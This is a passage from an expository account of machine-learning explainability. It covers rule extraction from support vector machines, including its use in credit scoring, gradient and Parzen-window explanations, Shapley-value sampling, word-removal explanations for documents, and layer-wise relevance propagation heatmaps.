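| Number of rules, pedagogical method | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

These rule sets are tiny, and no rule in the eclectic experiments has more than three conditions. Barakat and Diederich note that the number of rules didn't grow in proportion to the number of support vectors or features.

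Some of these results are less impressive than they look. In the hepatitis data, 48 of the 59 training patients belong to one class. If the test patients were similarly mixed, a program that gave every patient the same answer would be right about 81% of the time, nearly as often as the SVM. If the SVM also gave almost every patient the same answer, the extracted rules could easily reach high fidelity by doing the same.

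On the heart data, the rules were 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the SVM, which made about 20 mistakes on the 77 test patients. By the same arithmetic as for TREPAN, the rules gave the correct answer in about eight of those cases, so they could not explain why the SVM got them wrong.

The more serious problem is that linear SVMs gave the best results in all four eclectic experiments, so the figures presumably describe linear models, which already have one readable weight per feature. The experiments show that a few rules can imitate a linear SVM on a small medical dataset, but not how many rules a strongly curved boundary would need.

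### Credit scoring

Lenders had a stronger reason than most to want rules. The Basel II accord, an international agreement on bank capital, encouraged banks to build their own models for rating borrowers. According to *Linear and non-linear credit scoring*, by Van Gestel, Baesens and colleagues, the accord called for these models to be financially intuitive and easy to interpret as well as accurate. Supervisors would review the models, and Martens and colleagues conclude that they had to be transparent, which made SVMs less suitable but still allowed banks to use rules extracted from SVMs. A poster on the same research, *Adding Comprehensibility to Support Vector Machine Models Using Rule Extraction Techniques*, by Martens, Baesens and colleagues, calls comprehensibility in credit scoring and medical diagnosis a key requirement "and even a regulatory recommendation".

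For their 2008 overview, Martens and colleagues trained an SVM on a public dataset of German loan applicants. They extracted a TREPAN tree from it, then ran the rule-learning program RIPPER on the SVM's answers to get a list of rules. The list has five rules for "bad" applicants, and everyone else counts as "good". The first rule labels applicants "bad" if their current account is overdrawn and they rent their home. The third does so if their account is overdrawn and they want a loan for 30 months or more.

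A loan officer would probably accept those two rules. The fourth is much stranger, because it classifies applicants as bad if they have taken no previous loans or have duly paid back all of them. Martens and colleagues think a rule like this could keep a bank from using the model. They want models to be "justifiable", meaning consistent with what experts already know. For example, if two applicants differ only in income, the model should not accept the poorer one and reject the richer one. In 2008, no published work on SVM rule extraction had dealt with this requirement.

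The overview prints the German rules without their accuracy or fidelity, so a reader can't tell how much of the SVM's behaviour they capture. The poster reports, as a general result, that extracted rules lose only a small percentage in performance compared with SVMs.

Whether fidelity or accuracy matters more depends on how the bank uses the rules. If it makes decisions with the SVM and shows the rules to the supervisor, it needs high fidelity, because the rules misdescribe every decision on which they disagree with the SVM. If it makes decisions with the rules and uses the SVM only to help train them, accuracy matters more. Martens and colleagues describe both uses. The second is safer for a lender because the supervisor reads the model in use, but the rules are then no longer an explanation of a black box.

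Van Gestel and colleagues instead began with a readable linear model and added complexity in stages. The second stage allows an individual feature to have a curved effect where that makes financial sense. For example, in a model for rating insurers, investment yields above 5% do not improve the rating further, because they may be a sign of risk. The last stage adds SVM terms, which account only for what the simpler parts have missed.

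Supervisors wanted to understand a model as a whole, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. Martens and colleagues recognised this in 2008, and their alternatives to rule extraction include "inverse classification", which looks for the smallest change that would move a case into the other class. They present it as a way to give more specific reasons for a rejection. A bank could, for example, tell a customer how much more income would have led to a different answer. Credit scoring therefore had a use for local explanations before they became common.

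### What limited the approach

The most obvious limit is the number of rules. SVM+Prototypes tends to produce more boxes when it has more training examples, and people struggle with large models. Martens and colleagues cite an experiment in which people answered questions about decision tables, trees and two kinds of written rules. People did best with tables, but in every format they answered far fewer questions correctly about the more complex models. Martens and colleagues conclude that only small models are worth extracting. Ren adds that in most situations a method can't achieve high accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility together, and lists this as an open problem.

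A large number of features is a harder problem to solve. In both SVM+Prototypes and the method of Fung and his colleagues, every rule contains a condition for every feature. Such rules are short enough to read when the features are the four measurements of an iris, but in a text classifier with 10,000 words as features, each rule would have 10,000 conditions.

The boxes also become less useful as features are added. In the triangle example, the first box covered half the region. With n features and the boundary x₁ + … + xₙ = 1, the largest box has sides of 1/n and covers n!/nⁿ of the region, which is 22% for three features and less than 0.04% for ten. Real data aren't spread evenly, so choosing boxes by the number of examples they contain can do much better. But each new box creates up to n more regions to search.

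In 2008 Martens and colleagues knew of no rule extraction method for SVMs that dealt flexibly with large numbers of features, although SVMs were known to be especially good at such problems, with text and genetic data as the main examples. This was a serious failing, because rule extraction worked best on small medical and financial tables, where other classifiers were also an option, and was least useful on the problems that gave people the strongest reasons to choose an SVM. Gradients remain practical with many features, and by 2010 other researchers were computing them for the same kernel models, one prediction at a time.

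Some kernels don't use a list of features. A kernel can compare two DNA sequences by counting the short strings they share, which leaves no axes along which to draw a box. Images do have axes, one per pixel, but limits on pixel brightness mean as little to a reader in a box as they do in a tree. *Prototype Rules from SVM*, a chapter in the same book as Diederich's introduction, suggests a form of rule that fits kernels better. It assigns a case to a class if the case is similar enough to a chosen example, though the reader still has to work out what makes the two similar. A single rule of this kind was over 97.5% accurate on a well-known breast cancer dataset.

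### After 2017

Most of the rule extraction methods built specifically for SVMs appeared between 2002 and 2011. Some interest continued in credit scoring, and Setiono, Baesens and Martens published *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks and Support Vector Machines for Credit Scoring* in 2012. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote in their 2019 survey that work on explaining SVMs stopped in 2017, which is roughly right for rule extraction, although the decline was more gradual.

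SVMs still appeared in later studies, usually alongside other models. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, which seems to date from 2018, also covers boosted trees and SVMs, on 25 two-class problems. It uses ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves in turn as the test set, and remarks that people who extracted rules from single networks or SVMs very rarely tested their methods this way. The criticism applies to the medical experiments above, where the SVM's scores varied enough to make relying on a single split risky. It scored 95% on the breast cancer training data, with each patient left out in turn, but 83% on the one test set. For diabetes, the score rose from 86% to 95%.

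There is little sign of a separate field of SVM rule extraction in the 2020s, partly because researchers had replaced support vectors with queries for a model's predictions. Such queries work with any classifier, so researchers had no particular reason to keep working with SVMs.

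## Local gradients for Gaussian processes and support vector machines

Researchers were explaining single predictions before deep networks became widely used. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) computed gradients for the kind of kernel model that other researchers were still turning into rules. They submitted the paper to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in April 2009, and it appeared there in June 2010. Most work on explanation still dealt with whole models or whole datasets, but they overstated this in the abstract by claiming that decision trees were the only existing method that could explain a single decision. Their own review of earlier work describes several others.

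### What a ranking of features hides

At the time, researchers who wanted to know which features mattered usually ranked them once for the whole dataset. Baehrens and colleagues call this an "ensemble view". It roughly shows how useful each feature is overall, but not which features mattered in a particular case. It can also hide effects that cancel out, as when the gradients of σ(4·x₁·x₂) averaged to zero for both features.

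Their first illustration is a class whose examples fill a right-angled triangle, with the other class all around it. A feature ranking correctly gives the two features equal importance. Near the slanted side and the corners, both features affect the prediction. Near the vertical side, however, the prediction depends almost entirely on the horizontal position, and near the horizontal side it depends almost entirely on the vertical position. The ranking is misleading for points close to either of those two sides.

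Feature selection also differs in its aim. It looks for the features that keep prediction errors low, whereas Baehrens and colleagues wanted to explain the model's output whether or not it was right, which matters for debugging. TREPAN's trees failed to reproduce many of the network's mistakes, but a gradient taken from the model itself applies to a mistaken prediction as much as to a correct one.

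### The gradient of a kernel model

For a two-class classifier, Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation vector at an input x₀ as the gradient ∇p(x) at x = x₀, where p(x) is the model's probability for the positive class. The vector has one number per feature. The number's sign shows whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the probability, and its size shows by how much.

This definition needs a model that outputs probabilities, so they mainly used Gaussian process classification. This is a kernel method whose score f(x) is again a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. It also computes a variance v(x), which measures how uncertain the model is about the score. The probability is

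p(x) = Φ(f(x) / √(1 + v(x)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.98 if the variance is 0, but only 0.84 if the variance is 3.

To get the gradient, start with a single Gaussian kernel, written here as exp(−w‖x − xᵢ‖²). A larger w makes the kernel narrower. The derivative of the exponent along feature j is −2w(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ), where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in training example i. By the chain rule, the derivative of the kernel is that number times the kernel itself. The weights αᵢ are constants, so the derivative of the whole score is

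∂f/∂xⱼ = −2w Σ αᵢ (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ) exp(−w‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Each training example therefore raises or lowers the score by an amount that depends on its weight, its similarity to x and its distance from x along feature j. The model already computes the same exponentials for its prediction, so the gradient of the score needs only one more pass through the stored examples. The result is a list of features rather than examples. Researchers had struggled to get such a list from kernel models using rules.

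The gradient of the probability also has to take the variance into account:

∇p = φ(z) · [∇f / √(1 + v) − f·∇v / (2(1 + v)^(3/2))], with z = f / √(1 + v)

Here φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The second term in the brackets covers cases where a change in the input makes the model less certain. If v increases while f stays the same, the probability moves towards 0.5.

### When the score points the wrong way

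An SVM outputs a score and no probability, and the gradient of the score can be misleading. Take one feature, w = 1 and two stored examples, a "yes" at 0 with weight 1 and a "no" at 2 with weight −1. With no offset, the score and its slope are

f(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 2)²)

f′(x) = −2x·exp(−x²) + 2(x − 2)·exp(−(x − 2)²)

The boundary is at x = 1, halfway between the examples. At x = 0.5, the two terms of the slope are about −0.78 and −0.32, so the slope is about −1.10. Increasing x there weakens the "yes", as expected with the "no" example on the right.

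At x = −2 the slope is about +0.07, which, read as an explanation, means that increasing x would strengthen the "yes". But increasing x is the only way to reach a "no" from there, and a point at −2 is even farther from the "no" example than a point at 0. The slope has the wrong sign because a Gaussian kernel's value decreases with distance, so to the left of the "yes" example the score falls back towards zero, which is also its value at the boundary.

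Turning the score into a probability does not solve this. Baehrens and colleagues mention Platt's 1999 method, which passes an SVM's score through a sigmoid curve. If the curve rises with the score, the probability's slope has the same sign as the score's slope, so it still has the wrong sign at −2.

### A second classifier that imitates the first

Their solution is to imitate the SVM with another classifier, called a Parzen-window classifier, and to take the gradient of that. The method labels the training examples with the SVM's predictions and then estimates the probability of a class from its share of the total similarity:

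p̂(yes | x) = (sum of k(x − xᵢ) over examples the SVM labels "yes") / (sum of k(x − xᵢ) over all examples)

The kernel k is Gaussian, and its width σ is the only setting. Baehrens and colleagues choose the width that makes the imitation's labels match the original classifier's on the most test inputs. The explanation is then the gradient of the probability of the other class, which shows how to change the input to get a different label. In principle, the original classifier can label unlimited extra data for the imitation, though they warn that this needs care when there are many features.

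In the example above, a window with the same width as the SVM's kernel gives p̂(yes | x) = 1/(1 + exp(4x − 4)). This falls as x increases, so its slope is negative at both 0.5 and −2, as it should be. At −2, however, the slope is only about −0.00002.

This local method therefore depends on a global surrogate trained on the SVM's predictions, much as in pedagogical extraction, but nobody has to read the surrogate. It is a Parzen-window classifier, which stores every training example and is no easier to follow than the SVM. It only has to be smooth and have sensible slopes, so it avoids the trade-off between fidelity and size that limited trees and rule sets.

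Fidelity is a weaker guide here than it was for trees. In the example, every window width puts the boundary at x = 1, so the imitation always agrees with the SVM and has perfect fidelity. But widening the window from σ = 0.7 to σ = 2 changes the slope at −2 from −0.00002 to about −0.07, and which slope is the better explanation cannot be judged by counting disagreements. Baehrens and colleagues note that two classifiers that agree on all labels get exactly the same explanations under this method, even if one is much more confident than the other.

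### Flowers and handwritten digits

The imitation also provides gradients for models that have none. In their first experiment, Baehrens and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the iris data to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. The classifier assigns a flower the most common class among the four most similar training flowers, so its output jumps from one class to another and is flat in between. It misclassified 4 of 50 test flowers.

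The explanations depended mainly on petal length and width. The classifier put both *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica* in the class "not versicolor", but for opposite reasons, since *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones. Averaging the explanation vectors of the two species could largely cancel the values for petal length and width.

The second experiment used an SVM to tell handwritten twos from eights. The images had 16 by 16 pixels, so each explanation vector had 256 numbers, which the researchers displayed as a picture. They trained the SVM on 100 digits and tested it on another 100, of which it misclassified five. The Parzen-window classifier gave a different label from the SVM on 2% of the test digits.

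To interpret the explanation vectors, Baehrens and colleagues changed each digit in small, equal steps along its vector. Some twos gradually gained the missing strokes of an eight and lost strokes that did not fit. One "two" in the training data was really a dash included by mistake, and its vector also showed which strokes to add and remove. The method worked less well on eights, many of which never turned into twos. The researchers attribute this to those digits' position deep inside the cluster of eights. The vectors were also less distinct for test digits than for training digits.

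They judged these pictures by eye and did not count how many of the altered digits changed class. Even so, the experiment produced a readable explanation from pixels, which rule extraction could do little with. The explanation was readable because 256 values arranged as an image can show a missing stroke.

### Chemicals that cause mutations

The largest experiment used the Ames test, a standard laboratory test of whether a chemical causes mutations in DNA. Drug developers want to avoid chemicals that do, and chemists regularly must decide how to modify a promising compound. A general list of dangerous structures helps with that decision only if it applies to that compound.

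Baehrens and colleagues had mutagenicity test results for 6,512 compounds. They described each compound by how many times it contained each of 142 molecular substructures, then trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds and explained its predictions for the other 4,512. The area under the ROC curve was 0.84, so the classifier would rank a random mutagenic compound above a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time. Because the classifier outputs probabilities and has an exact gradient, they could compute the explanations directly from it, without a second model to imitate it.

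They compared the gradients with what chemists already knew. Of ten toxicophores (substructures known to make molecules mutagenic), nine had mostly positive gradients. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, appeared in very few compounds in the data. All five substructures known to counteract toxicophores had mostly negative gradients.

Next they ranked all 142 features by average gradient to test whether someone without this knowledge could have discovered it. The nine toxicophores had an average rank of 19, and aromatic nitrosamine came 81st. The five protective substructures had an average rank of 138, close to the lowest possible average of 140. Averaging worked well here because these features affect most compounds in the same direction.

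An epoxide, one of the ten toxicophores, generally makes a molecule mutagenic, but chemists had known since 1983 that it does not do so in steroids. Steroids are a family of molecules with four fused carbon rings, and they include many hormones and the active ingredients of contraceptives. The model had picked up this exception. Almost all non-steroids that contained an epoxide had positive gradients for that feature, while almost all steroids that contained one had gradients just below zero. A statistical test of whether steroids and non-steroids follow the same distribution gave a p-value of 0.00, to two decimals. When the researchers compared a random group of compounds with the rest, the p-value was 0.12.

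A made-up example shows how a global ranking would miss this. Suppose 95 of 100 compounds with an epoxide are non-steroids with a gradient of 0.30, and the other five are steroids with a gradient of −0.02. The average is 0.284, almost the same as if there were no steroids. A chemist who relied on it might reject a steroid because of an epoxide that is harmless according to the model.

A decision tree could represent the exception by testing for steroids first and then for epoxides. But a program like TREPAN places its limited number of nodes where they correct the most disagreements with the model. If steroids made up 2% of the inputs and the tree were wrong about half of them, splitting that group could raise fidelity by at most one percentage point, so a small tree might never include the exception. Gradients give each compound its own explanation, however rare its type.

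Baehrens and colleagues overstate what happened when they conclude that their method discovered the behaviour of steroids. They had already singled out steroids when they divided the data, by balancing the two classes within that group. The explanation vectors do not identify which compounds belong together, so someone still has to group them. A more promising finding is that aliphatic nitrosamine, another toxicophore, also seemed to matter less in steroids. This pattern was less clear, but the researchers knew of no earlier discussion of it in the pharmaceutical literature.

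A gradient also doesn't translate directly into advice for a chemist. It describes the effect of very small changes, but the features are counts, so a chemist can add only whole epoxides, and adding one may change other counts too. Baehrens and colleagues write that adding toxicophores will raise the predicted probability, but the gradient supports this only if the slope stays much the same over the whole step.

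### Zero gradients and flat regions

The gradient is zero wherever the probability reaches a peak. Baehrens and colleagues give an example with three clusters in a row, the middle one in one class and the outer two in the other. Only the horizontal position matters, but the gradient is zero at the centre of the middle cluster, so a reader might conclude that no feature matters.

Their solution is to use second derivatives, which measure how the slope itself changes. These form a table called the Hessian matrix, whose leading eigenvector gives the direction in which the probability of the other class grows fastest. In the example this direction is horizontal, and it has no sign because moving either left or right leads to the other class. For the 142 features of the chemical data, the Hessian would contain 10,153 different numbers, compared with 142 in the gradient.

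Where the probability is completely flat, second derivatives are also zero and do not help. For models explained by imitation, Baehrens and colleagues recommend a wider Parzen window. They tested three widths on an SVM. The narrowest window followed the SVM most accurately but gave zero vectors for points well inside a class. The middle width gave those points useful vectors towards the other class. With the widest, only two directions remained, and some vectors pointed the wrong way.

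They consider the middle width more useful in practice, even though it follows the SVM less closely. Users therefore have to give up some fidelity for a more informative explanation, as they do when they choose a small tree over a large one. This choice does not arise for a probabilistic model like the one in the chemical experiment.

A Gaussian process has a different problem at the edge of its data, because its probability returns to 0.5 far from any training example. If the predictions near the edge are negative, the probability rises towards 0.5 further out, so the explanation vectors point away from all the data, including the positive examples. Baehrens and colleagues reply that these vectors are too short to matter. That is a good answer for someone comparing thousands of compounds, but less reassuring for someone with one unusual compound, who will probably compare its features only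 with each other and not notice that the whole vector is short.

Outliers are also a problem, because a single mislabelled example can distort the model around it, and this affects the gradients even more than the predictions. To reduce the effect, they suggest averaging the gradients of all points in a small box around the input.

### Leaving features out

Researchers in Ljubljana were developing a different kind of local explanation at the same time. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko measured a feature's influence on one prediction by comparing that prediction with what the model would predict without knowing the feature's value. Most models can't accept a missing value, so one has to either retrain the model without the feature or average its predictions over the feature's possible values. The second option only requires querying the model.

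Later that year, *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2008) tested this method extensively, found several shortcomings and proposed a new method that accounts for interactions between features. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) used the expression "1 OR 1" to illustrate the main problem. The result is 1, and it stays 1 if either value is unknown, so leaving out one feature at a time suggests that neither matters.

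They solve this by considering every possible set of known features. If both values are unknown, and 0 and 1 are equally likely, the expected result is 3/4. Learning either value raises this to 1, and then learning the other adds nothing, so the first value revealed contributes 1/4 and the second contributes 0. Averaged over both orders, each contributes 1/8, and together they account for the whole difference between 3/4 and 1. This average is called the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper with introducing it to explain single predictions.

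Gradients have the same problem with redundant features. A smooth version of OR is p = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), and at (1, 1) both of its slopes are zero. The slope in any other direction is a weighted sum of these two, so it is also zero, even though Baehrens and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method allows changes in any direction, including combinations of features. Their second-derivative method does work here, because it picks out the direction in which both features change together. Lowering both to 0.5 reduces p from 1 to 0.75.

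Using all sets of features takes a lot of computation, because n features have 2ⁿ sets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the contributions by sampling. For each sample, their program picks a random order of the features and a random input. It replaces the random input's values with those of the case being explained, one feature at a time in that order, and records how much the prediction changes when it replaces the feature of interest. The average change over many samples approaches the Shapley value.

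In the worst case, the method needs about 65,000 samples per feature to estimate 99% of the contributions to within 0.01, and each sample requires two predictions. Explaining one compound with 142 features would then take more than 18 million predictions, although real models usually vary much less than the worst case. On an ordinary laptop, most explanations took less than a minute. The method failed on a heart-rhythm dataset with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted model took more than an hour.

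Baehrens and colleagues considered extending the Ljubljana approach to deal with flat regions but expected this to require a lot of computation. Saving computation was therefore already a reason to use gradients when the models being explained were still kernel methods.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had a practical reason to accept the extra computation. If a hospital replaces its classifier with a better one of a different type, it also has to change any explanation method designed for the old one, and staff must learn to read a new kind of explanation. A method that only queries the model avoids this. They applied theirs to a random forest that predicted whether a patient's breast cancer would return. For one patient, the forest predicted that the cancer probably wouldn't return, mainly because few of her lymph nodes contained it. They report that oncologists found such explanations very useful,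 though the 2010 paper gives no measurements to support this.

### Removing words from a document

Text classifiers can have tens of thousands to millions of features, one for each word or phrase. Martens and Provost (2011), in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, proposed a local method for explaining these classifiers. Martens had surveyed rule extraction from SVMs three years earlier.

In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, the later version of the paper, Martens and Provost explain why rules don't suit this problem. The number of words is one obstacle. Extracted rules also leave some classifications unexplained, and people often want an explanation for only one document, such as a web page whose owner complains that a filter has wrongly blocked advertising on it.

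They did not think feature scores solved the problem either. A vector with thousands of non-zero values is hard to read, and even the highest scores do not show which combination of words led to the decision. They added that existing local methods could not handle so many features computationally, but their evidence was the running time of the sampling method. The objection hardly applies to exact gradients, which take little computation.

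Their explanation is a set of words whose removal from the document changes its class, where removing only some of those words would not be enough. For one web page that a classifier had labelled as adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome", "enter" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because such sites often greet visitors with a request to confirm their age. The explanations typically had about a dozen words. This approach also deals with the OR problem, because if either of two words is enough for the classification, the explanation has to contain both.

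Martens and Provost did not expect local explanations to replace global ones everywhere. Regulators of credit scoring still expected the whole model to be comprehensible, and Martens and Provost write that lenders generally used linear models with a few well-understood variables, even where non-linear models predicted better.

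## Layer-wise relevance propagation: heatmaps for kernel classifiers and deep networks

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) explained single predictions of both kernel classifiers and neural networks with one method, layer-wise relevance propagation. The method divides a classifier's score for an image among the image's pixels, and the result can be shown as a heatmap. Other researchers had already made heatmaps for deep networks in 2013, by using the gradient or by covering part of the image with a grey square.

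### Gradients and grey squares

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image I₀ its score S for a class is roughly

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

so w can stand in for the weights of a linear model. Their heatmap shows the size of the slope at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour channels. They cite Baehrens and colleagues for a similar earlier technique but, unlike them, drop the sign. The map therefore shows where a small change would affect the score, but not whether it would raise or lower it.

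Getting this gradient takes one run of backpropagation, the procedure that also trains such networks. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. If unit i feeds the units j of the next layer through weights wᵢⱼ, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · g′(zⱼ) · ∂f/∂xⱼ

where zⱼ is the weighted sum entering unit j and g is the function that the unit applies to it. The previous step has already supplied the slopes on the right, so each connection needs only one multiplication or so.

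To test the maps, Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. They treated the 5% of pixels with the steepest gradients as part of the object, used a program to extend that region to similar colours, and drew a box around it. The error rate was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winner had trained for the localisation task, while their network was trained only on class labels. Their own entry from the previous year, which was trained on marked objects, had an error rate of 50.0%. These results show that the gradient carries information about where an object is, but they don't establish which pixels the network relied on, since a network can also use the background.

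Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on a wheel, so looking only at the strongest feature would have led to the wrong explanation.

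This occlusion test resembles the method from Ljubljana that removes one feature at a time, and it has the same weakness. If a picture shows two dogs, covering either one may not change the prediction. The test also needs many predictions for one heatmap, for example 784 if the square moves in steps of eight pixels across a 224-by-224-pixel image.

### Dividing the score

Bach and colleagues wanted to explain a classifier's score for an image by giving every pixel a relevance R, positive if the pixel supports the class and negative if it counts against it, so that the relevances add up to the score. A gradient describes how the score would change, and they object that the gradient at an image has no direct relationship to the score there. It may also point towards a nearby peak on the same side of the class boundary, which does little to explain why the image is on that side.

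The method first gives the output unit a relevance equal to the score, then passes relevance backwards. If unit j receives zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ from input i, and all its inputs together sum to zⱼ, the rule sends this much back to input i:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from each.

For example, suppose an output unit has inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, weights 3 and −2, and no bias. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so the score is 4. The relevance of x₁ is 6/4 × 4 = 6 and that of x₂ is −2/4 × 4 = −2. These sum to 4, exactly the relevance of the output unit. The relevance of x₂ is negative because x₂ lowered the score.

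The same holds across layers, because the fractions zᵢⱼ/zⱼ for each unit add up to 1. Suppose this unit is in a hidden layer with a second unit that computes −x₁ + 4x₂ = 2, and the network's output is the first unit plus twice the second, which is 8. Each hidden unit then has a relevance of 4. The first passes back 6 to x₁ and −2 to x₂, as before, and the second passes back −4 and 8. So x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 6, which again add up to the score.

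When a unit has a bias, the relevance its inputs receive no longer adds up to its score. If the single unit had a bias of 1, its score would be 5, but the inputs would still receive 6 and −2, and the remaining 1 would stay with the bias. A bigger problem arises when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 6 and −5.9 sum to 0.1, so the rule would split a relevance of 1 into 60 and −59. Bach and colleagues prevent such large shares by adding a constant ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 1, the shares shrink to about 5.5 and −5.4, but more than 90% of the relevance is lost.

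Another version of the rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. In one setting that Bach and colleagues used for photographs, the positive inputs share twice the unit's relevance, and the negative inputs share the unit's relevance with its sign reversed. For the single unit without a bias, this gives 8 and −4, where the basic rule gives 6 and −2. Both pairs add up to 4. Dividing the score by the size of the contributions and ignoring their signs gives 3 and 1, which also add up to 4, but the positive value for x₂ implies that it supported a score that it lowered. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to show that conservation does not determine a unique explanation or guarantee a sensible one.

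Many networks use rectified linear units, which leave a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In these networks, the basic rule gives each input a relevance equal to its value times the slope of the output with respect to that input. If the two hidden units above are of this kind, for example, the slopes are 1 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. Multiplying these by the input values, 2 and 1, gives the relevances, 2 and 6. The two calculations agree because an active unit's output equals its sum and cancels the denominator in the rule. Only the modified versions of the rule give different results in these networks.

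All these rules assume that each unit applies a function to a sum in which each term depends on one input. The attention layers in transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply two signals that each depend on the network's input. Relevance propagation therefore needs another rule for dividing relevance between the factors of a product.

### A kernel classifier treated as a stack of layers

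In the early 2010s many image classifiers were SVMs that used a "bag of words". A program describes many small patches of an image, compares them with a vocabulary of typical patches called visual words, and summarises how strongly each word occurs. The SVM classifies the image from that summary. Bach and colleagues treat these steps as layers and pass relevance back through them.

They begin by dividing the SVM's score among the visual words. This is easy if the kernel is itself a sum over features. An example is the histogram intersection kernel, which adds up the smaller of two images' values for each word. With V words, the relevance of word d is

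R_d = b/V + Σᵢ αᵢ min(xᵢ_d, x_d)

where xᵢ_d is the value of word d in support vector i. Here one can simply regroup the terms of the SVM's formula by feature, and nothing is lost. A Gaussian kernel doesn't split up in this way. For that case, they look for a nearby point where the score is zero and multiply the gradient at that point by the distance to it along each feature.

The method then divides each visual word's relevance among the patches in proportion to their contributions to that word, and divides each patch's share evenly among its pixels. For example, if a wheel-like word has a relevance of 3 and six patches contributed to it equally, each patch gets 0.5.

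The resulting heatmaps were plausible and sometimes exposed a classifier's mistakes. An SVM's heatmaps for cats were positive on fur, but also on wood and plaster with a similar texture. Blue sky seemed to help in recognising aeroplanes. A heatmap for a neural network trained on handwritten digits showed strong positive relevance in the empty space at the top of an open 4, where a 9 would have a closing stroke.

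Bach and colleagues tested the digit heatmaps by inverting pixels in order of relevance and tracking the network's output. Inverting the most relevant pixels first quickly lowered the output for the true digit, while inverting pixels with scores near zero lowered it much more slowly. This shows that the ranking of pixels reflects something about the model, but not that the exact values are right.

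The method was used on text as well as images. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes applying it to both bag-of-words SVMs and neural networks.

### Why a picture could replace a rule

Pixels make poor conditions for rules because the same pixel can show different things in different images. Bach and colleagues trained one digit network on copies shifted by up to four pixels vertically and horizontally, so that it would learn shapes and not positions. Each digit could appear in up to 81 places. A rule that recognises a 4 might require the pixel in row 6, column 14 to be white, but the gap at the top of the 4 moves with the digit, so the condition would hold for some copies and fail for others. A rule set would need many versions of the same rule, and readers would have to plot the coordinates to see what each one described.

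A heatmap avoids both difficulties. It covers a single image, in which the gap has one position, and a viewer recognises the coloured pixels as a gap without needing a definition. This helps to explain why methods moved from whole models to single predictions and from surrogates to scores. However, this is an inference from such cases, and Bach and colleagues do not give it as a reason. They mention fitting a tree to a network and extracting its rules as a different way of understanding the network.

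The argument is limited because a heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not what about them matters. Relevance on a sheep could be due to its wool or its outline. The argument also doesn't apply to a table of blood pressures and ages, because each column means the same thing for every patient.

### The cost of a backward pass

Propagating relevance uses each connection about once, as a prediction does, so a heatmap takes about as much computation as one extra prediction, however many layers the network has. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) describes the computation for a closely related method as proportional to the number of connections, the same as for a prediction or a gradient. Bach and colleagues could produce heatmaps for a ready-made ImageNet network on a modest CPU.

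Other local methods needed far more computation for images. The sampling method from Ljubljana would in the worst case need about 6.5 billion predictions to make one heatmap for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, if the pixels were not grouped first.

But the speed of computing gradients better explains why researchers chose them over other local methods than why they gave up surrogates. One of Craven's larger trees, with 31 tests and 10,000 inputs for each, would take about 310,000 queries. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million images, going through them 70 times in around 12 days on a single graphics card, or about 88 images a second. At that speed, the queries for such a tree would take about an hour, and the same tree could be used to explain every prediction. So the time needed for queries did not rule out pedagogical extraction from deep networks. This reasoning doesn't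 apply to decompositional extraction, which has to work through the units in every layer.

### Horses and a copyright tag

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used relevance propagation to compare a deep network with an SVM based on Fisher vectors. A Fisher vector records how the patches in an image differ, on average, from a set of typical patches. With the usual normalisation, a linear SVM on these vectors is equivalent to a kernel method on the unnormalised ones. Sebastian Bach, the first author of both 2015 papers, later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin.

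Both models had to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs from the Pascal VOC 2007 collection. The table shows average precision, which is 100% when a classifier ranks every image that contains the object above every image that doesn't.

| | Horse | Boat | Sheep | Chair | Mean of all 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 80.45% | 70.88% | 49.58% | 51.92% | 59.99% |
| Deep network | 81.60% | 77.20% | 74.04% | 51.04% | 72.12% |

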